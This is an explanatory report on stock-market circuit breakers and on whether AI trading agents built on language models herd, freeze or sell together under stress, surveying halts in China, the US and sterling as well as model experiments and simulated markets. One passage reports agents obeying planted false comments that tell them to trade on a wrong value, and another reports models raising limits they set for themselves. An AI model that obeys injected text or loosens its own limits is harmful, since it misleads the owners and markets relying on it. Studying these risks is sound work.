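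The main argument against halts is that people may rush to sell before one begins. Suppose an investor has to sell 1,000 shares today. Selling them all now would push the price down by $1, so the investor would receive an average of 50 cents a share less, or $500 in total. Selling half now and half this afternoon, after new buyers have arrived, would cost only $250. But if a halt closes the market for the rest of the day, the investor must hold 500 shares overnight. If that costs an extra $2 a share, or $1,000, the investor should sell everything now once the chance of a halt exceeds 25%.

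When many investors make this calculation, their early sales can push the market over the threshold. In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues trace this "magnet effect" to a model that Subrahmanyam published in 1994. The effect should be weaker when halts are shorter. If a halt lasted only 15 minutes and waiting cost the investor 20 cents a share, getting caught would cost $100. That is less than the $250 saved by splitting the sale, so the investor would have no reason to rush even if a halt were certain.

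### A model in which halts make markets more volatile

Chen, Petukhov and Wang show that a halt can do harm even in a market with no panic, hidden information or shortage of buyers. In their model, two groups of investors disagree about a stock, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more of it. The optimists can tolerate the risk while they can sell at any moment. But they can't sell during a halt and could lose everything, so they sell shares to repay all their debt before the halt begins. The price drops until the pessimists are willing to buy those shares.

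Suppose optimists value the stock at $100 and pessimists value it at $94. Without a breaker, the price is roughly the average of the two valuations, weighted by each group's wealth. If optimists own 90% of the wealth, the price is $99.40 without a breaker but must be $94 at the moment a breaker closes the market. If each group owns half the wealth, the drop is smaller, from $97 to $94. The breaker therefore disturbs prices most when pessimists hold little of the wealth.

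The optimists start selling before the price reaches the threshold because they expect the closure. In Chen and colleagues' main example, the market closes after a 5% fall. If the price reaches that threshold early in the day, daily volatility rises to 6%, nearly double what it would be without a breaker. Late in the day, when the closure would be shorter, it rises to 4.5%, compared with 3% without a breaker. The breaker makes daily price ranges above 6.5% less common but ranges between 4.5% and 6.5% more common. A regulator who sets the threshold using data from before the breaker was introduced will therefore underestimate how often the breaker will trigger.

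In this version of the model, the market stays closed until the end of the day. That is closer to the US rule for a 20% fall than to the 15-minute halts at 7% and 13%.

The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), adds a test on real data. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the researchers used trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As that distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, and returns became more skewed towards large falls. This fits the model, but a market that has just fallen 6% would probably be turbulent even without a breaker.

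### China's four days with a circuit breaker

The strongest evidence for a magnet effect comes from China. The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, lost 45% between June and August 2015, and regulators introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A 5% move in the index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m. Its loss reached 7% less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., twelve minutes after the opening, and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Investors could trade for roughly 13 minutes that day. The regulators suspended the breaker from 8 January.

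The thresholds were only two points apart, so after the first halt everybody knew another small fall would lock them in until the next day. In the example of the investor with 1,000 shares, this is when rushing makes sense.

Jian and colleagues studied second-by-second data on Chinese stock index futures. As the index approached a circuit-breaker threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, but ordinary volatility didn't rise and prices were no more likely to fall than before. This pattern didn't appear in a comparison period that had no breaker, though the index moved far enough to have triggered one. Near a threshold, more traders wanted to trade immediately, while the supply of standing offers stayed about the same.

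In *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, Wong, Kong and Li (2020) likewise find a magnet effect in both the index and individual stocks. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) conclude that the breaker added volatility and made prices adjust more slowly to new information.

All three studies rely on the same two bad days, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Jian and colleagues also assume that no major economic news arrived while the breaker was in force, and some of the selling might have happened without the breaker. Still, trading lasted only one minute after a 15-minute pause, which is hard to reconcile with the pause having calmed traders.

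Chen thinks China's thresholds were too tight for such a volatile market. A 5% threshold is five times the typical daily move in a market that moves 1% a day, but only twice the typical move in one that moves 2.5%. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose builder copies a 5% halt from a stock portfolio into a crypto account.

### Four US halts in March 2020

As Covid-19 spread in March 2020, the US breaker fired four times in eight trading days. All four halts were at the 7% threshold.

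| Date | Time of halt | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the 7% and 13% thresholds don't act as magnets. It argued that prices kept falling after the halts and turned at levels unrelated to either threshold. I find this unpersuasive, because the magnet effect concerns what happens before a halt. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second, so investors in the stock market had little time to rush to trade before them. Prices slid towards the threshold during normal trading only on 18 March, over about two hours. The Working Group's better example is 11 March, when the index was down 6.07% at its lowest, short of the 7% threshold.

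The WFE, a trade body for exchanges, examined detailed trade and quote records and found that traders tended to trade less aggressively just before the halts, the opposite of a magnet effect. Exchanges were in effect evaluating their own rule in both studies, but the WFE's finding at least covers the period just before a halt, when a magnet effect would appear.

There is more agreement about what happened after the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compares changes in trading around the halts with changes in a control group, and reports that volatility and the bid-ask spread increased immediately after trading resumed. But investors also traded more, and in particular bought more of the stocks that had fallen hard, which is roughly consistent with the argument that halts give buyers time.

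The Working Group's data support the same conclusion. All S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and volatility soon returned to the level of other days in that turbulent spring. Stocks that hit their price bands after reopening were usually rising.

A 15-minute halt can be fairly harmless without achieving much, and this evidence doesn't show that the halts were necessary. Chen saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market approached the threshold, and told Vereckey that the market "probably would have been fine without the trading halts".

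### Pauses in single securities

Exchanges pause single securities much more often than whole markets, which gives researchers more data. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, analysed 3,271 short interruptions on two large European exchanges and found no magnet effect, whether or not the exchange published its thresholds. Trading slowed as prices approached a threshold, and falling prices began to recover. These results differ from China's, but the European interruptions were short, so traders lost much less by getting caught in one.

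Jian and colleagues list earlier studies that find a magnet effect and others that don't. Most of these studies examine price limits on single stocks.

A pause can also affect securities that are still trading. Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that suspending a share did not improve trading in that share but, in falling markets, helped stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares. Fortune's *Shut down! Why the world's stock markets kept going quiet last week* (2020) quotes a source at a European stock market who said that pauses in individual stocks had worked well, but that market-wide halts could increase uncertainty.

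On 24 August 2015, though, pauses in single US securities seem to have made matters worse. Share prices dropped steeply at the opening, and Limit Up-Limit Down caused almost 1,300 pauses that day, most of them in exchange-traded funds (ETFs). Trading firms normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many of the underlying shares were paused or hadn't opened yet. The firms couldn't tell what the ETFs were worth or protect themselves by trading those shares, and some ETFs fell far below the value of their holdings.

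Suppose an ETF holds equal amounts of 100 companies, and 20 of them are paused. If those 20 might reopen anywhere between their last price and 20% below it, the ETF's value is uncertain by 4%. A cautious firm would bid 4% less for it. That is close to the limit of the ETF's own 5% band, so another small sale could pause the ETF too.

The S&P 500 fell less than 6% that day, so the market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger. If it had, the ETFs and their holdings would at least have stopped trading at the same time.

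How a security reopens also seems to affect whether it is paused again. After the halts of March 2020, some exchanges extended an ETF's reopening auction if the price was about to land outside set limits. The Working Group found that ETFs with this protection were less likely to be paused again in the next half hour than ETFs without it. The two groups of funds may have differed in other ways, but the result is plausible because an extension gives buyers more time to respond to a bad price.

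### Sterling, October 2016: a pause in one market only

Currencies trade mainly through banks and electronic platforms, with no central exchange that could halt the whole market. The much smaller currency futures market in Chicago does have automatic pauses. Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, sterling fell by more than 9% against the dollar in about 40 seconds. It regained most of the loss within ten minutes.

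Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace (2018), in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, calculated that the sell orders they could observe should have lowered sterling by 1.03% to 2.87%. The 1.8% fall in the first 15 seconds was within that range, but the rest of the fall was far too large for those orders to explain.

BIS's *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017) attributes the event to several factors, including the time of day, sales to hedge options, stop-loss orders and inexperienced staff. The futures pause may also have contributed. Some banks use the futures price as a guide when they quote currency prices, and the pause took that guide away. A passage from the BIS report quoted in The Independent says that the futures halt, together with a lack of orders on the main currency platform, encouraged "further withdrawal of liquidity by providers reliant on data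 from those venues".

Dealers did withdraw. *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018) uses regulatory records of privately traded currency derivatives. During the crash, dealers' trading volume was less than 1% of its normal level, and the cost of buying and then selling again was about 60 times higher. When dealers buy currency from clients, they usually resell it to other dealers. Trades between dealers made up 61% of transactions in normal times but only 2% in the crash, so a dealer who bought sterling was likely to be stuck with it. Hedge funds and other financial firms bought instead, at worse prices.

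It is much less certain that the futures pause caused the withdrawal. Noss, Pedace and colleagues (2017), in *The October 2016 sterling flash episode*, say only that their results "might support" this explanation. Massad (2016), who chaired the CFTC, reported in *Remarks of Chairman Timothy Massad before the Conference on the Evolving Structure* that stop orders didn't play a significant role in the futures market, and that the pauses came after the 15 seconds in which most of the fall in futures took place. The pauses therefore can't have started the crash, though they may have deepened its last part or delayed the recovery.

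A partial halt isn't always harmful. The futures pause of May 2010 left the stock market open, and prices began to recover right afterward.

Sterling matters here because a dealer's software can withdraw when a price it relies on stops updating, even if it hasn't reached a loss limit. Many builders would sensibly give an AI agent a similar rule, such as "cancel all orders if the price feed is more than five seconds old". If thousands of agents use the same feed, a pause at its source could stop them all, including those that trade elsewhere.

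### Why thousands of private freezes are different

When the US circuit breaker fires, exchanges tell the whole market why trading has stopped. On 18 March 2020, NYSE also announced that it would reopen at 13:11:17. Many exchanges accepted new orders during the halt, and each stock's main exchange then held an auction, which matches the waiting orders at a single price. Potential buyers knew when to come back and that others would be there.

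Agents that freeze independently provide no such information. Other traders see only that bids have disappeared, which they may take as a sign of bad news. They can also keep selling, whereas an exchange halt makes both sides wait. As in the earlier threshold example, a private freeze therefore deepens a fall if the agents were mostly buyers and softens it if they were mostly sellers.

Restarting is also a problem. If 4,000 agents freeze in the same minute and each has a 15-minute timer, they all resume in the same minute, with no auction to match their orders. If each agent waits for its owner's approval, the first buyers to return might face the remaining sellers almost alone, which gives every owner a reason to let others go first.

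Stopping together is difficult even for exchanges. In March 2020, staff at the Chicago futures exchange heard about each halt on a conference call and then stopped trading by hand. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during these delays. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that went through too late. The futures exchange has since changed its rules so that stock index futures reopen five minutes before stocks, which gives investors a price to go by. Exchanges also rehearse halts several times a year, and a rule that NYSE filed with the SEC in 2022 requires a joint report within six months of any new halt. Owners of private agents have no common rehearsal.

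### Agents that see a halt coming

The breaker's thresholds are public, so an AI agent can work out how close the market is to a halt. An agent that manages savings without borrowed money has little reason to rush to sell before a halt, since it loses almost nothing by waiting 15 minutes. An agent with borrowed money is closer to the optimists in Chen and colleagues' model, because it can't reduce its position while the market is closed. The incentive to sell early would be strongest near the 20% threshold, which ends the trading day. The MWCB Working Group lacked the data to draw a conclusion about a magnet effect there.

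Fast agents might also wait longer than humans do before rushing to sell. A human trader who needs an hour to sell a large position has to start while the market is still some way from the threshold. An agent that can sell in a second could wait until the index is down 6.9%. If many agents did this, the market might look orderly until just before the halt and then drop suddenly. This is speculative, though the magnet effect in China did take the form of sudden jumps. Clapham's European results are more reassuring, since trading slowed near the thresholds however active high-frequency traders were.

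Regulators could also change what sets off a halt. In the model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the magnet effect is weaker if halts depend on volatility instead of the price level. Chen suggests looking for direct signs of disorderly trading, because a large fall may be a correct response to bad news.

Even agents that don't anticipate a halt could sell together when it ends. Suppose the market stops at 7% down, and three groups of agents have stop-losses at 7.5%, 8% and 8.5%. In continuous trading, these might fire one after another, giving buyers some time to respond. But if more bad news arrives during the halt and trading resumes at 9% down, all three groups sell at once. Trading did resume at lower prices on 16 March 2020. The reopening auction has no record of stop-losses that exist only in the agents' own code, so the reopening price doesn't account for those sales, which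 reach the market just after it opens.

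## Experiments: do language models react alike under stress?

A stop-loss in code triggers at the same price whichever AI model runs the agent, but the model still makes other decisions, such as whether to sell before that price, buy the dip or stay out of the market. Researchers have tested these decisions mostly on language models. If different language models all choose to sell or stay out when the market falls, they add to the sales and the loss of buyers that guardrails cause at the same time.

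### How alike are different models?

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between a stock's price and its true value, recent price moves, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered every scenario five times, and the researchers averaged its orders.

Models that all buy an underpriced stock have a good reason to act alike, so Ross and colleagues removed the part of each order that the underpricing explains. For each model, they fitted a straight line that predicts its order from only the gap between the stock's value and its price, then subtracted the prediction from the actual order. Suppose a stock is worth $120 and trades at $100. One model usually buys half a share per dollar of gap, so the line predicts 10 shares, but it buys 6. Another usually buys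 one share per dollar, so its line predicts 20, but it buys 15. Both buy less than predicted. If they tend to do so in the same scenarios, their leftover orders are correlated.

The leftover orders were correlated, and more strongly between models that score well on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. If that trend holds, stronger models will act more alike than the ones tested. But part of these results may have more ordinary explanations. A weak model's orders probably contain more random noise, which lowers its correlation with every other model. If models stop increasing their orders once the gap is large, a straight line would fit badly and miss in the same direction for all of them. Ross and colleagues also acknowledge that the leftover orders include sensible reactions to analysts' views or recent prices.

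Ross and colleagues found that whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, and they conclude that using more providers would not address the main cause of correlation. The evidence for this is thin, because their paper lists two models from each of four companies, and any seven of those eight models form only three same-company pairs out of 21. None of these pairs compares two copies of the same model, although thousands of customers of a single provider might all be using one model.

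Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, tested copies of small open models. After the same announcement of a new share issue, markets with only Mistral agents produced only buy orders, and markets with only Qwen agents produced only sell orders. Most markets that mixed three model families had orders on both sides or none at all. So the choice of model can matter a great deal, at least for small models.

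#### The risk floor

Leftover orders tend to cancel out if they are independent. If they are correlated, some of the imbalance remains however many agents take part. With N agents, the variance of their average leftover order is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²,

where σ² is the variance for a single agent and ρ is the average correlation between agents. The first term shrinks as N grows. The second, which Ross and colleagues call the risk floor, does not.

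They estimate σ² at 0.021 and the floor at 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Ten agents would have a variance of 0.011, and a thousand would still have 0.010. If the agents were independent, the variance would be 0.002 with ten agents and practically zero with a thousand. But the floor covers unexplained buying as well as unexplained selling, so it doesn't measure the size of a crash.

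Spiro (2026) found a much higher correlation in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, which asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. But this measure makes models look more alike than they are. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because each error would depend only on what happened. Market models such as Kohli's need an estimate of how closely agents' views agree, and neither study measured this during a market crash.

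### Good and bad information

Acting alike can also stabilise a market. Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in a stock whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later dropped to $90. They started with traders who bought and sold at random, and gradually replaced them with agents that all ran on the same language model. For each of the three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as the agents' share grew. With only agents trading, the average gap was $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded most aggressively on mispricing, and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which traded least aggressively. However, the simulation gave the agents a noisy estimate of the true value, an advantage real traders lack.

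The researchers then added false information. In every round, all agents read eight comments claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. Suppose the true value has just jumped to $120 while the price is still $100. An agent that believes the comments puts the value at $92 to $96, so it sells a stock it should be buying. In a market of only such agents, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as with random traders.

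When the comments were harmless, every order moved the price towards the true value, but when they were false, only 42% to 68% of orders did, depending on the model. Adding agents therefore made the price more accurate with harmless comments and less accurate with false ones, although the agents were equally alike in both cases. The false comments were more unanimous than real news usually is, and they also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measures obedience.

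Wang and Saxena found a similar reaction to a single headline. They gave three newer models (gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash) a position of 300 shares and an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for its accounts. gpt-5.6-luna sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold in every case. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. All three also sold every time after reading a fake press release that had cut Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

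The models disagreed when the researchers replayed two other false reports, one of them a 2013 tweet from a hacked news agency account. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in at least 90% of decisions, while Luna held in 318 of 324, usually because the report needed confirmation.

### Do models follow the crowd?

The Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) found less herding among language models than among people. Hansen and Lee repeated, with language models, an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. In the experiment, an asset will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees the price and the earlier trades, and then buys, sells or passes.

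Four models took the professionals' place: two versions of Claude, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. In the two versions of the game that the professionals had played, the models bought on a good hint and sold on a bad one in 61% of decisions in one version and 97% in the other, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. The models made the same trade whatever their hint in 9% and 0% of decisions, compared with 19% and 12% for the professionals. When the models did this, they always traded against the crowd.

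This independence came partly from a mistake. In one round, a model with a bad hint bought after four sales in a row had pushed the price down to 15.52. It reasoned that a bad hint still left a 30% chance that the asset was worth 100, so its expected value was 30. This ignored the evidence from the earlier sales. If those traders had followed their own hints, the expected value was only about 7. An agent that reasons like this would buy during a cascade of stop-losses, which would help the market. The agent would profit if the sales were purely mechanical, but lose money if the sellers were acting on information about the asset's value.

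A prompt can weaken this independence. When Hansen and Lee told the models at which points following the crowd was the best choice, the models followed it in 47% of decisions in one version of the game, where doing so would have been best in 82%. When the colours were changed so that red stood for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided much as before. An unfamiliar signal could therefore mislead all the agents on one model without affecting agents on other models.

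#### A run on a fund

In a market run, each investor must guess what the others will do. *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, studies this with a simulated investment fund. Of its 50 investors, 30 can withdraw early and receive 1 each. To pay out 1, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, and those who stay bear the cost. When the fund's investments are moderately strong (0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1), an investor who stays receives 1.10 if nobody withdraws, but 0.72 if the other 29 who can withdraw early all do. Staying is better if at most 13 others withdraw.

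The researchers compared two kinds of AI investor. The first used Q-learning, a simple method that learns by trial and error which action earns the highest reward. These investors coordinated well, but once the fund could default, they withdrew far too often, even when staying invested would have been better regardless of what the others did.

Suppose the fund pays 2 with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. If everybody stays, staying is worth 1.6 on average and withdrawing is worth 1. After each result, the program moves its estimate of what staying is worth a tenth of the way towards what it received. Five defaults in a row take the estimate from 1.6 to 0.94, and the program starts to withdraw. Because it experiments less over time, it may never correct this estimate. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after the cat that sits on a hot stove once and then avoids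 cold ones too. A default hits every investor who stayed, so these programs come to undervalue staying at the same time.

The second kind of investor was DeepSeek's R1, a language model. The risk of default barely changed its decisions. All 30 copies withdrew when the fund was clearly weak and stayed when it was clearly strong. When the fund was between these extremes, the copies split, although all had the same prompt and the researchers had set randomness to its minimum. Some copies expected the others to stay, some expected them to withdraw, and some considered both equally likely.

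The copies' reasoning became much more alike when each received a slightly different private estimate of the fund's strength. They all expected the others to withdraw below some threshold, as in Morris and Shin's theory. But at a strength of 0.55, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed, because their estimates differed. The experiment used only one language model and one decision per investor, so it can't show how a mixture of models would behave as a run develops.

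### Why the experiments disagree

Differences in what the agents knew explain most of the disagreement. In Hansen and Lee's game, each trader receives a private hint, so much of the diversity comes from the experiment's design. If 1,000 agents always follow their own hints and the asset is worth 0, about 700 get a bad hint and sell, while about 300 get a good one and buy. If all 1,000 read the same hint instead, there is a 70% chance that they all sell and a 30% chance that they all buy. No agent copies another in either case. Hansen and Lee state that they do not study shared models or shared data.

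It also matters how clearly the information points to one action:

| Situation | Information | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Report of an investigation | Shared and clear | All three usually sold everything |
| False comments on value | Shared and clear | Often traded in the wrong direction |
| Moderately strong fund | Shared but ambiguous | Copies of one model split |
| Price fall without news | Shared but ambiguous | Three models reacted differently |
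| Herding game | Private and fairly clear | Mostly followed their own hints |

In these experiments, models acted most alike when they shared information that clearly indicated what to do. In a real crash, models might react differently to a sudden, unexplained fall, then more alike once an explanation for it is widely shared.

The wording of a story can also change which models trade. In Li and Bandyopadhyay's simulated markets, five agents ran on each of three model families. Mistral agents placed 17.5% of the orders after a factual announcement of layoffs, but 57.4% after a version that explained the layoffs, and the agents as a whole switched from net selling to net buying. A regulator who knew only that the agents were split equally among three families would therefore not have known how diverse the orders were.

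### Do models stop when losses grow?

No published experiment appears to give different language models the same portfolio, let the losses grow, and measure when each model sells or stops, though a few come close. The survey *Agentic Trading* lists simultaneous stop-losses as a plausible risk when agents are similar, but it doesn't measure them.

The reactions of Wang and Saxena's three models differed much more when prices fell without any news than when there was bad news. After a 6% fall, DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases if its position was already losing, Gemini in at most a third, and Luna never. But every losing position was 3% below its purchase price, so the experiment can't show whether Luna would sell at a loss of 10% or 20%.

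In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) followed six models through a series of losses, though on a slot machine rather than in a market. Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time. Bets lost 10% on average, so the best choice was to stop immediately. When bets were fixed at $10, each model went bankrupt in at most 3.1% of games. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, they went bankrupt in 5% to 72% of games, depending on the model.

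A follow-up with Llama 3.1 8B compared fixed and variable bets. With a fixed bet of $70, the model usually stopped after its first loss and went bankrupt in 2% of games. When it could choose a new bet of up to $70 each round, it played about 16 rounds and went bankrupt in 85% of games. A $70 loss leaves only $30, so the fixed bet itself may have caused some of the stopping. Still, the same model could look cautious or reckless depending on whether the rules let it change its bet after a loss.

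When the prompt asked the models to set a target for their winnings, they later raised it in 25% to 37% of games. If a builder lets a model set its own loss limit, the model might change that limit too.

Newer models aren't necessarily more cautious about losses. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) gave several GPT models choices such as losing 45 for certain or taking a 50% chance of losing 90. GPT-4.1 gambled more often than GPT-4o, which gambled more often than GPT-4. An agent with that preference might hold on to a falling stock in the hope of a recovery. These were single choices, though, and the models are now old.

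The closest evidence of different models withdrawing together comes from a second experiment by Li and Bandyopadhyay. They added one favourable and one unfavourable comment to the facts of six corporate events. On average, all three model families then traded less, and buy orders fell by more than half. These markets were not crashing, but the result suggests that mixed news could cause buyers using different models to withdraw at once. The effect may have come from the added length rather than the opinions, since the experiment did not include a neutral text of equal length.

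A better test could give ten models the same portfolio, deepen the loss one percentage point at a time, and record the loss at which each model first sold or stopped. That loss would be the model's unwritten threshold. If all ten thresholds lay between 8% and 9%, the models would behave much like agents with a shared stop-loss. If the thresholds ranged from 3% to 30%, the models' own decisions would be less likely to start a cascade.

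In *Project Logos* (2026), BIS, the Bank of England and the Bundesbank are building a simulator that could help show whether language models react alike under stress. It will compare portfolio managers that run on language models with others that follow fixed rules, focusing on how the language-model managers interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time. According to the project's poster, it will also examine what amplifies market moves under stress and which interventions change the agents' behaviour. In June 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing, with no results on its page.

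### Limits can fire together without similar judgement

Similar judgement is neither necessary nor sufficient for guardrails to fire together. The two agents in the earlier chipmaker example disagreed about which shares to buy but still reached the same drawdown limit in the same fall. By contrast, suppose 100 agents run on the same model and share a gloomy forecast, so each holds only 10% of its account in shares. If all shares fall 10%, each agent loses 1% of its account, and none reaches a 5% drawdown limit.

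Ross and colleagues describe something similar in their simulated market. The agents started with similar portfolios, so they ran out of cash or shares at similar times, whichever model family they used. These limits acted as accidental stopping guardrails. According to their analysis, mixing model families removes the correlation that comes from shared training, but not the correlation that comes from shared circumstances.

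Similar judgement can still make agents' guardrails more likely to fire at the same time, by giving the agents similar portfolios long before a crash. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that language models recommend similar investments to different clients. Letting the models search the web made the portfolios more diversified, but it made the GPT-5.4 models' recommendations more alike across clients. If thousands of owners follow such advice, their accounts will lose about the same percentage on the same day.

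The software around a model can have the same effect. In the live crypto fleet that Barton and colleagues studied, agents saw a ranked list of candidates, and the rate at which they picked one jumped by a factor of 1.75 at the cut-off for the top three. Agents that read the same list could pick the same coin and later take the same loss, even if their models would otherwise have disagreed about the coin.

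## Simulated markets: guardrails that sell and guardrails that stop

Two simulations from the autumn of 2026 seem to disagree about guardrails, in large part because their guardrails do different things when they fire. In Kohli's simulated market, AI agents sell shares when a guardrail fires, and guardrails are the main reason why the agents deepen a fall. In the market that Wang and Saxena built, agents stop trading and keep what they have, and guardrails keep them from deepening a fall. The two markets also differ in who is left to buy and in how long a fall lasts.

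### A market of savings agents

Kohli simulates agents that manage savings. Each client keeps between 30% and 90% of their money in shares and the rest in cash, and nobody borrows. The market has 20 stocks, all in large US companies. Kohli draws their returns from real returns between 1990 and 2022, in blocks that average 20 days, so that turbulent days cluster as they do in reality. The agents' own trades then push the simulated prices up or down.

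Every agent forms opinions about the stocks, but it adjusts the portfolio to match them only when the client talks to it. The chance of a conversation is 10% if the market didn't move the day before and 55% after a move of three standard deviations. The risk check runs every day for every client, even without a conversation. It uses a volatility target for half of the agents and a drawdown control for 30%, and the agent makes any resulting trades the same day.

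All these agents start to sell at about the same point, when market volatility passes 20%, even though their volatility targets range from 6% a year for the most cautious clients to 18% for the boldest. This is because each target is 20% times the share of the client's portfolio in stocks, and the portfolio's volatility is roughly the market's volatility times that same share. The 20% threshold is barely above these stocks' long-run average volatility of 19%.

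The drawdown controls fire at different times, even though every client has the same 15% threshold. A client with 90% in shares reaches it after the market has fallen about 17%, and a client with 30% in shares only after a fall of 50%. Reading the thresholds in the code would therefore give the wrong prediction for both kinds of guardrail, since the volatility targets differ between clients but fire together.

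A fairly small group of agents can move this market because their holdings are large compared with daily trading. In the model, a year's trading equals the value of the whole market, so a day's trading is about 0.4% of that value. Agents that own 5% of the market can match a day's trading by selling 8% of their holdings. Under Kohli's square-root rule, selling a full day's volume lowers the price by one day's volatility, which might be 1% in a calm market and 4% in a very turbulent market. Only 5% of the outstanding selling disappears each day as new buyers arrive, so about half of it remains after 14 trading days.

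Kohli isolates the agents' effect on prices by tracking the gap between the index and the level it would have without their trades. The main measure, synchronized liquidation at risk (SLaR99), is how much that gap worsens in the worst 1% of five-day periods. If the index drops 6% in a week and would have dropped 4% anyway, the measure counts only the remaining 2%.

### How much the agents add

SLaR99 rises with the share of the market that agents own, from 62 basis points at 1% to 141 at 5% and 216 at 15%. At a 5% share, the agents' own trades lower the index by at least 1.41% in about one five-day period in a hundred.

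The first 1% of the market adds nearly as much as the step from 5% to 15%, because under the square-root rule each further sale moves the price less. There is no critical share at which the market suddenly becomes unstable. Kohli also tried linear impact with a guardrail on every agent, and SLaR99 then rose from 308 basis points at a 5% share to 1,052 at 20%. Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that square-root rules understate crashes in the whole market, which is a reason to take the larger numbers seriously. The smaller numbers aren't exact either, since what appears to be the same baseline gives 141 in one batch of runs and 195 in another.

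With the same opinions and the same kinds of guardrails, the AI agents cause between 1.47 and 1.90 times as much tail loss as the older automated adviser, which reviews each client once a month. The ratio depends on their share of the market. At a 5% share, it is 1.82 with a margin of error of 0.79, so the direction of the difference is more credible than its size. The AI agents also check risk daily, react to client conversations and trade on smaller deviations from their targets, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

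A supervisor who watched ordinary volatility would miss these effects, because index volatility over ten simulated years is 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when agents own 15% of the market.

### Two investors' worth of opinions

The agents' opinions are much less diverse than the number of clients suggests. If the average correlation between two agents' opinions is ρ, a very large group of agents behaves like 1/ρ independent investors. Kohli calculates this correlation as

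ρ = (1 − h)[c + (1 − c)H].

H, the chance that two randomly chosen clients use the same AI provider, was 0.66 in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5% of chatbot use. The agreement between different providers' models, c, is 0.48, which Kohli takes from Ross and colleagues. Kohli assumes that h, the part of an opinion that reflects the client's own circumstances, is 0.4. The correlation between clients' opinions is then about 0.49, so millions of clients have roughly two investors' worth of independent opinions. Even if no two clients shared a provider, the number of independent opinions would rise only to 3.5.

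Crashes, as measured by SLaR99, didn't become more severe when Kohli increased concentration from fully independent opinions to one provider for everyone. Among agents with strong opinions, SLaR99 was lower with a single provider (144 basis points) than with independent opinions (205 basis points).

The main reason is that these opinions mostly move money between stocks, while the guardrails move it from all stocks into cash. If every agent prefers a chipmaker to a bank, one price rises, the other falls, and the index barely moves. When Kohli let the agents act more strongly on their opinions, price distortions between stocks grew from 327 to 445 basis points, while SLaR99 fell from 195 to 186.

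Under a square-root rule, concentrated opinions can even reduce the average price fall caused by the common selling. Suppose daily volatility is 1% and the guardrails sell a fifth of a day's volume of each stock. If nobody has traded before, each price falls by 1% × √0.2 ≈ 0.45%. Now suppose the agents had already bought half a day's volume of the chipmaker and sold half a day's volume of the bank, moving the prices up and down by 0.71% respectively. After the guardrails fire, the chipmaker is up 0.55% and the bank is down 0.84%, so the average has fallen by 0.14% instead of 0.45%.

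This cushion disappears if impact is linear, because a sale of a given size then lowers the price by the same amount regardless of earlier sales. In Kohli's runs with linear impact, concentration made no clear difference. So it's reasonable to believe that concentration doesn't worsen these sell-offs, but not that it protects anyone.

If one provider's model produces overly pessimistic readings of the news for five days, the damage depends on how many clients use it. In the simulation, such an error lowered the index by up to 105 basis points when the provider served 80% of clients, but by only 19 when it was one of ten equal providers. An error that affected every provider lowered the index by about 122 to 128 basis points, however the clients were distributed.

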